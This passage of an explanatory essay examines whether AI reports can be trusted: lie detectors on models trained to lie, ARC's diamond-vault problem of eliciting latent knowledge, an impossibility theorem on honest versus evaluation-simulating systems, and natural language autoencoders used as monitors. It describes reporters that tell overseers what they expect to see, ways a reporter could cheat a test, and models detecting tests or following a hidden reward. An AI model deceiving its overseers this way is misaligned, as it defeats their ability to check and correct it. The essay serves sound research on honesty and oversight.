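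*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) studies lies more directly, using 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and in other tasks. When a prompt told models to lie, all four lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which judged the written reasoning, was right about 82% of the time, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

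### Truth, common opinion or belief

Even a probe that passed all these tests might be tracking the truth, what most people say, or what the model believes. To tell these apart, we need statements on which they differ:

| Statement | Is it true? | Do most people say it? | Does the model act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N'Djamena is the capital of Chad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A popular mistake that the model avoids | No | Yes | No |
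| A false claim that only this model relies on | No | No | Yes |

Most tests of probes use statements like the first, which can't separate the three. von Klinski and colleagues test whether probes can recover a model's "default belief" while it plays a character, but they discard every question that the default assistant gets wrong, so a probe for truth and a probe for the model's beliefs would give the same answers on the rest. Implanted facts are more useful because they are of the third kind. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified many of them as true.

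*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a probe for what people in a past era believed pointed in an almost completely different direction from the truth probe. So models seem to represent at least some common opinions separately from truth. But the paper warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than belief.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest how a truth direction might arise. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements appeared near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. It learned to separate the two because this helped it predict what came next. If the same thing happens in large models, a truth direction may track what reliable writers tend to say rather than truth itself. What they say would usually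 be true, but where they shared a mistake, the direction would mark the false claim as true.

A state of this kind could still be a belief if it guides action and responds to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria cover guiding action but largely leave out responding to evidence, because they set aside how beliefs should change over time. When an agent reads that Chad's government has moved from N'Djamena to Abéché, the probe's answer and the flight the agent books should both change. If researchers then reversed the change inside the network without removing the text the agent had read, the agent should book a flight to N'Djamena again. A reporter trained to describe such states in words would have to pass the same test.

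## The diamond in the vault: when may a system's report be taken as true?

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers included Paul Christiano, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows about things its developers can't check. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes ARC's illustration of the problem, an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond. The system's sensors and traps have become too complicated for the owners to follow, so they can only check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens and steals the real one, the owners will still see a diamond.

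Suppose one part of the system, the predictor, models what happens in the vault. It may represent both the photograph and the missing diamond. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in English. When the predictor represents the diamond as gone, the developers want the reporter to say so.

### Two reporters with the same training reward

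To train the reporter, people watch recordings from the vault and write down what they take to be the right answers. An algorithm then adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. ARC worried that this could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator reads off whether the predictor represents the diamond as present and reports that in English. A human simulator works out what a person watching the recording would think and reports that.

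Both reporters answer "Yes" when nobody touches the diamond and "No" when a thief takes it in full view of the camera. Their answers differ only when the recording would fool a person. If the training data contains no such recording, both reporters get the same reward. If it contains one, and a fooled person labels it "Yes", the human simulator gets more reward because it predicts the mistake.

ARC considered about a dozen remedies and found none entirely satisfactory. One is to have a skilled operator stage thefts that fool the camera and then label the recordings correctly, since she knows where the diamond is. This penalises a reporter that simulates ordinary viewers, but not one that also predicts which tricks the operator is likely to try. That reporter would still fail on a trick she could never have thought of.

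Another remedy is to favour simple reporters, because looking up the diamond's location should take less work than simulating a human mind. But if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, finding the diamond in that representation may take more work.

The developers could also connect the reporter to a predictor that works very differently, much as one might test a supposed translator of Chinese with a recording in a language the translator doesn't know. A direct translator should stop giving sensible answers, while a human simulator would answer as usual. But training could defeat this test by producing a human simulator that gives nonsensical answers whenever the predictor is unfamiliar.

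### Why truth under some interpretation is cheap

Perhaps the developers could exclude the human simulator by requiring the reporter to use a dictionary that links English words to parts of the predictor, and to give only answers that are true of the predictor's activity according to that dictionary. A logician would object that this requirement excludes almost nothing.

In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name and a property or relation to each predicate. "The diamond is in the vault" is true under an interpretation if the object it assigns to "the diamond" has the property it assigns to "is in the vault". Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Logicians can build such interpretations out of numbers or any other large enough supply of objects, and a network with billions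 of parameters contains a very large supply.

A reporter could therefore work like this:

1. Work out what the people who label the recordings would say.
2. Find a dictionary under which that answer is true of the predictor's activity.
3. Give the answer.

Each answer would be true under the dictionary the reporter had found for it, but the reporter would still tell the owners that the diamond is there when they are looking at only a photograph of it.

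Wrong dictionaries can also fit by luck. Suppose the predictor has a million states, each on or off at random, and training includes ten scenes. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns across ten scenes, so about a thousand states would match the right answers to "Is the diamond there?" by chance. With 40 scenes there are over a trillion patterns, and even one state is very unlikely to match by chance. But more scenes don't rule out a dictionary that depends on what people think, because people supply the answers.

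Translators between human languages have an advantage over the reporter, because a speaker of the other language can correct their misunderstandings, while the predictor provides no feedback on the reporter's translations. Even without such correction, Davidson's interpreter can hear what her speaker says when a rabbit runs past.

### Swapping the diamond and the ruby

Suppose the vault holds a diamond, a ruby and a pearl. The predictor has three states, A, B and C. A is 1 when the diamond is there and 0 when it is gone, and B and C track the ruby and the pearl in the same way, but the developers don't know this. In training, thieves always take all three objects or none.

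| What happens | A | B | C | "The diamond is there", if "diamond" means A | "The diamond is there", if "diamond" means B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody breaks in | 1 | 1 | 1 | True | True |
| Training: thieves take everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | False | False |
| New case: a thief takes only the diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | False | True |

A dictionary that swaps "diamond" and "ruby" gets every training answer right, as well as any sentence that combines those answers using "and", "or" and "not".

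The developers can expose the swap by asking "Is the diamond there?" after a thief has taken only the diamond. They need a question that distinguishes the two stones, because the answers to "Is anything missing?" and "How many are left?" would be right under both dictionaries in every scene.

This works only if somebody knows where the diamond is. If nobody does, the developers can intervene on the predictor instead. Suppose that a bell rings when anyone lifts the diamond from its stand, and that the ruby's stand has no bell. The predictor forecasts sounds as well as pictures, and people can already read those forecasts. If the developers change A from 1 to 0, the forecast includes a ringing bell, but it doesn't if they change B. This is evidence that A represents the diamond, and the developers can get it without looking inside the vault, as long as they know how the bell works.

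No question or intervention would detect a more thorough swap. In such a swap, "diamond" means B and "ruby" means A, but "is there" also changes meaning, so that it applies to B when A reads 1, to A when B reads 1, and to C when C reads 1. "The diamond is there" is then true exactly when A reads 1, as it was before the swap. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used reinterpretations like this to argue that the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to.

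The owners should worry about dictionaries that agree with the right one only in the cases people can check. Putnam's kind of swap isn't a concern, because a dictionary swapped that way gives the right answer even when a photograph covers the lens.

### Matching what would happen

If truth under some interpretation is too easy to get, we need an account of what makes one interpretation the right one. In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Abram Demski points out that the truth schema doesn't provide one. Someone who thinks that true beliefs correspond to reality can use the schema to name that correspondence, but won't learn from it what the correspondence is. A deflationist can agree, since she thinks a theory of meaning should explain how words are linked to things.

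Demski imagines Alice judging whether Bob's beliefs are true. She can only compare them with her own beliefs, and she first has to translate both into shared terms. If Bob says the door is on the left, she needs to know which way he is facing before she can translate "left" into "west". The predictor's states also need translating, but nobody has the information needed to do it.

One of Demski's candidates for the link is counterfactual structure, or what would change if something else did. A computer model of a hurricane has this kind of link to the storm, because changing the air pressure at one point in the model has much the same effects as changing it in the real hurricane. To find where the predictor represents the diamond, we would look for a state whose effects in the network match the diamond's effects in the vault, as the test with the bell does in a simple case.

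This fails when a system reasons from effects back to causes. A theft makes the stand empty, but in the predictor, a sign that the stand is empty may produce the state that represents a theft. If researchers then switch off the "theft" state, the "empty stand" state may stay on. People may also be wrong about what causes what, a problem Demski suggests reducing by averaging over all the causal stories that people consider possible.

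A more demanding version tests the reporter on suppositions. Asked to suppose that the diamond is gone, the reporter has to alter the predictor so that it reasons as if the diamond were gone. It then has to answer further questions, such as whether the bell has rung, using only the altered predictor and without being told the supposition. People check whether the answers fit together. An ordinary human simulator can't do this, because it ignores the predictor and so can't tell what to suppose.

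Demski also describes how a reporter could cheat on this test. It could write the supposition in an unimportant part of the predictor, read it back when answering, and then say what a person would think given that supposition. Such a reporter would look suspicious because it would consult the same place whatever the question. Demski leaves open whether developers could use this pattern to repair the proposal.

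### Tracking the truth

Demski's other candidate comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge as belief that tracks the truth. The guard knows that the diamond is in the vault if it is there, she believes that it is, she wouldn't believe this if it weren't there, and she would believe it if it were.

Suppose the predictor has seen someone push the first domino in a row and expects the last one to fall. If somebody secretly glued the last domino down, the predictor would still expect it to fall. If we read Nozick's third condition as a claim about interventions, it implies that the predictor doesn't know the domino will fall even when nobody has glued it, which seems wrong. Demski therefore prefers to read these conditions as claims about probability. On this view, to trust a reporter we need a high correlation between its saying something and that thing being true.

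The correlation has to last, however. Suppose that thieves come on 100 of the 1,000 nights in training, and that the reporter wrongly says "The diamond is there" after two of those visits. When it says this, it is right on 900 nights out of 902, or 99.8% of the time. Then thieves discover the photograph trick and use it on half of their visits. If the reporter is a human simulator, its report will now be right on 900 nights out of 951, or about 95%, even though it is wrong on all 50 nights when the trick works.

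Demski also turns tracking into a definition of translation. Imagine a probability model that covers both the world and the predictor's whole computation. The reporter's answer to a question X should then be:

P(X | everything the predictor computed)

This gives a clear target, and Demski finds it "remarkably plausible" if the model is good enough. But a good enough model would have to estimate the probability that the diamond is there even if the predictor describes the world in terms unlike ours. To do that, it would already need to relate those terms to diamonds, which is the translation problem again. A model that reasoned perfectly would also work out consequences that the predictor had missed, so its answers would no longer be reports of what the predictor knows.

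One could use the probabilities that people would reach if they studied the predictor for as long as they liked. Demski admits that this is a bit absurd, because it amounts to telling people to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out. But it does set a standard, because people could have no rational grounds for relying on some other reporter if they still distrusted it after unlimited thought.

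Tracking is less convincing as an account of meaning than as a reason for trust. A state that tracks the diamond also tracks the weight on the stand and usually the sparkle on the screen. If tracking determined meaning, the state would mean all of these to different degrees, but the sentence "The diamond is there" is only about the diamond.

### What is true and what the system believes

If a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy that fools the predictor too, a reporter meant to tell the truth about the vault should say that the diamond is gone, while one meant to report what the predictor represents should say that it is still there.

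Which one we want depends on why we are asking. The owners want to know about the diamond. A developer who suspects that the system has been helping thieves wants to know how it represented the situation when it acted, even if that representation was mistaken. A reporter that was always accurate about the vault would be little use to her, because its reports wouldn't show her the system's mistakes. It would also be much harder to build, because it would need more information about the vault than the predictor has.

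Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the difference exactly in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let Y be what the question is about, such as where the diamond is, let *o* be everything the system observes, and let P_A be the probabilities in the system's own model of the world.

- An answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y.
- An answer y is honest if and only if P_A(Y = y | *o*) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | *o*) for every possible answer y′.

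In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and he follows them, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks they took bribes. When he overrules a correct report, he too is honest, because he says what he thinks is most likely.

The definition works well for yes-or-no questions but is too permissive for others. Suppose a system assigns a 40% probability to the diamond being in the vault, 35% to the thief's car and 25% to the bottom of a river. By this definition, it would be honest for the system to say flatly that the diamond is in the vault, even though it considers this probably false. It shouldn't say so under the belief norm of assertion.

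### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues first consider a system that observes enough to settle where the diamond is. They show that in suitable environments, once the system's abilities pass a certain threshold, its best guesses will always be right, so its honest answers will be exactly the truthful ones. It might seem, then, that developers could get honesty just by rewarding true answers.

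The difficulty is that some person or mechanism has to decide which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues call this the evaluator, and assume that it rewards answers that match its own best guess. A system that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator", a more general name for ARC's human simulator.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally on this reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. It states that a training strategy may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system if three conditions hold:

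- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- There is some situation outside training in which the evaluator would be wrong.
- The strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in the training situations.

Several assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the system is never wrong about what it observes. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it can't see enough. The results about capable systems and predictable mistakes add technical conditions, for instance that giving an answer doesn't change what the answer is about.

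Real systems may well break the assumption of shared variables. Until the 1860s, nobody knew that "jade" referred to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a system at that time could tell them apart and predicted that a process in the vault would turn one into the other. If the owners asked whether the jade would still be there, "Yes" would be correct but would leave out a change they might care about a great deal. A good reporter would warn them that their question was too coarse to capture it.

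The theorem makes precise an ambiguity that ARC had already noticed. An honest system and an evaluation simulator both do as well as possible in training, so a method with no preference between them could produce either. We can't infer from the theorem how likely each outcome is. Friedl and colleagues write in their abstract that it rules out any strategy that uses only feedback on behaviour and is certain to produce honesty, but the proof covers only strategies with no such preference. Real training algorithms find some solutions more easily than others, and one of them might reliably find the honest system, though we couldn't tell from the rewards that it did.

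Developers can also let the evaluator observe more things directly. The vault's owners, for example, could open the door on some nights and look. They could then be fooled in fewer situations, but they probably could not check everything they want to ask about.

A third possibility is to base the feedback on the system's internal activity as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on this. The approach requires a way to read that activity that doesn't have the same problem as the reporter.

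### Turning internal activity into text

The most direct attempt so far is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one token and writes a short description in English. The other receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. The usual score is:

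variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the researchers use this indirect score because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so they can't check a description directly. Researchers trained earlier translators on questions with known answers, so the training could cover only what they already knew.

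Reconstruction doesn't need those answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings either. If the copy that writes always used "ruby" for "diamond", and the copy that reads always took "ruby" to mean "diamond", the numbers would be reconstructed just as well. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how much depends on those summaries, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers asked Claude for false descriptions instead, then trained the pair as usual. This pair explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a pair that started from ordinary summaries, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. For the ordinary pair, that figure fell from 21% to 7.6% during training, so its descriptions became less accurate as its reconstructions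 improved.

This is close to the logician's objection in practice, but it isn't a pure case of swapped meanings, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when everything else was false. That word carries much of the information needed for the reconstruction. In a separate run, descriptions of only the end of the passage reached 67%.

Another experiment added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave the reading copy no information and took up space. Training of this kind can remove uninformative text, but it puts much less pressure on the system to correct a false description that varies regularly with the activity.

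Anthropic's larger models gave better results, but these were still far from reliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a passage were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes.

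In further checks, rewording the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This suggests that the two copies weren't passing information through a code hidden in the choice of words. But these checks wouldn't reveal a consistent swap, such as "ruby" for "diamond", because the French word for "ruby" could stand in for "diamond" just as well.

Changing a description and watching the model's behaviour is a stronger test. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The descriptions of its activity mentioned this reward, although its answer didn't. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into numbers, and pushed the model's activity in the direction of the difference. The model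 then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't insert the word "odd", so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. In another experiment, the researchers tried to change a poem's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded only about half the time.

Researchers can also change the situation and see whether the descriptions change with it. Some descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 took a conversation to be a test, even when its output never mentioned this. Such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests.

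Other evidence sometimes confirms a description. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user to be a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gave Anthropic's assessment, as of 3 December, that turning a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their reliability is becoming more important because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems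 without writing out its reasoning.

### When to accept a report

Suppose the reporter says "The diamond is in the vault", and nobody can look. The owners may take this as true if they have good evidence that all of the following hold:

1. The words have a stable meaning. "Diamond" picks out the same thing in every question, whatever answer people expect, and the reporter warns them if the predictor draws a distinction that their question ignores.
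2. The report depends on the predictor's state. Changing the state that represents the diamond changes the report, while changing only what a viewer would think doesn't.
3. The report is right in hard cases. These are staged thefts that would fool an ordinary viewer but whose outcome somebody knows.
4. The predictor is reliable about where the diamond is.
5. The present case is enough like the tested ones. If thieves have a new trick, the old tests may not apply.

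A developer who wants to know what the system believes can drop the fourth condition, since a system can believe something false. The staged thefts should then test whether the report matches the predictor's state, even when the predictor is wrong. She also needs to require that this state responds to evidence and guides what the system does. If the state represents the diamond as gone, the system should stop guarding the empty stand, unless it has some other reason to go on. If the state doesn't meet this condition, the report could still be true in the way a thermometer's reading is, but it wouldn't express a belief, so it would have only thin truth-aptness.

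A deflationist can accept all of these conditions. The reliability condition requires only that the diamond usually is in the vault when the predictor represents it as there. The condition about meaning is the hardest for her because she can't use truth to explain what "diamond" picks out, but she can appeal to what causes a state, what the state does and why training preserved it. She would reject only a further demand that the report correspond to a fact in some sense beyond the diamond's being in the vault, and that demand wouldn't give the owners anything more to check.
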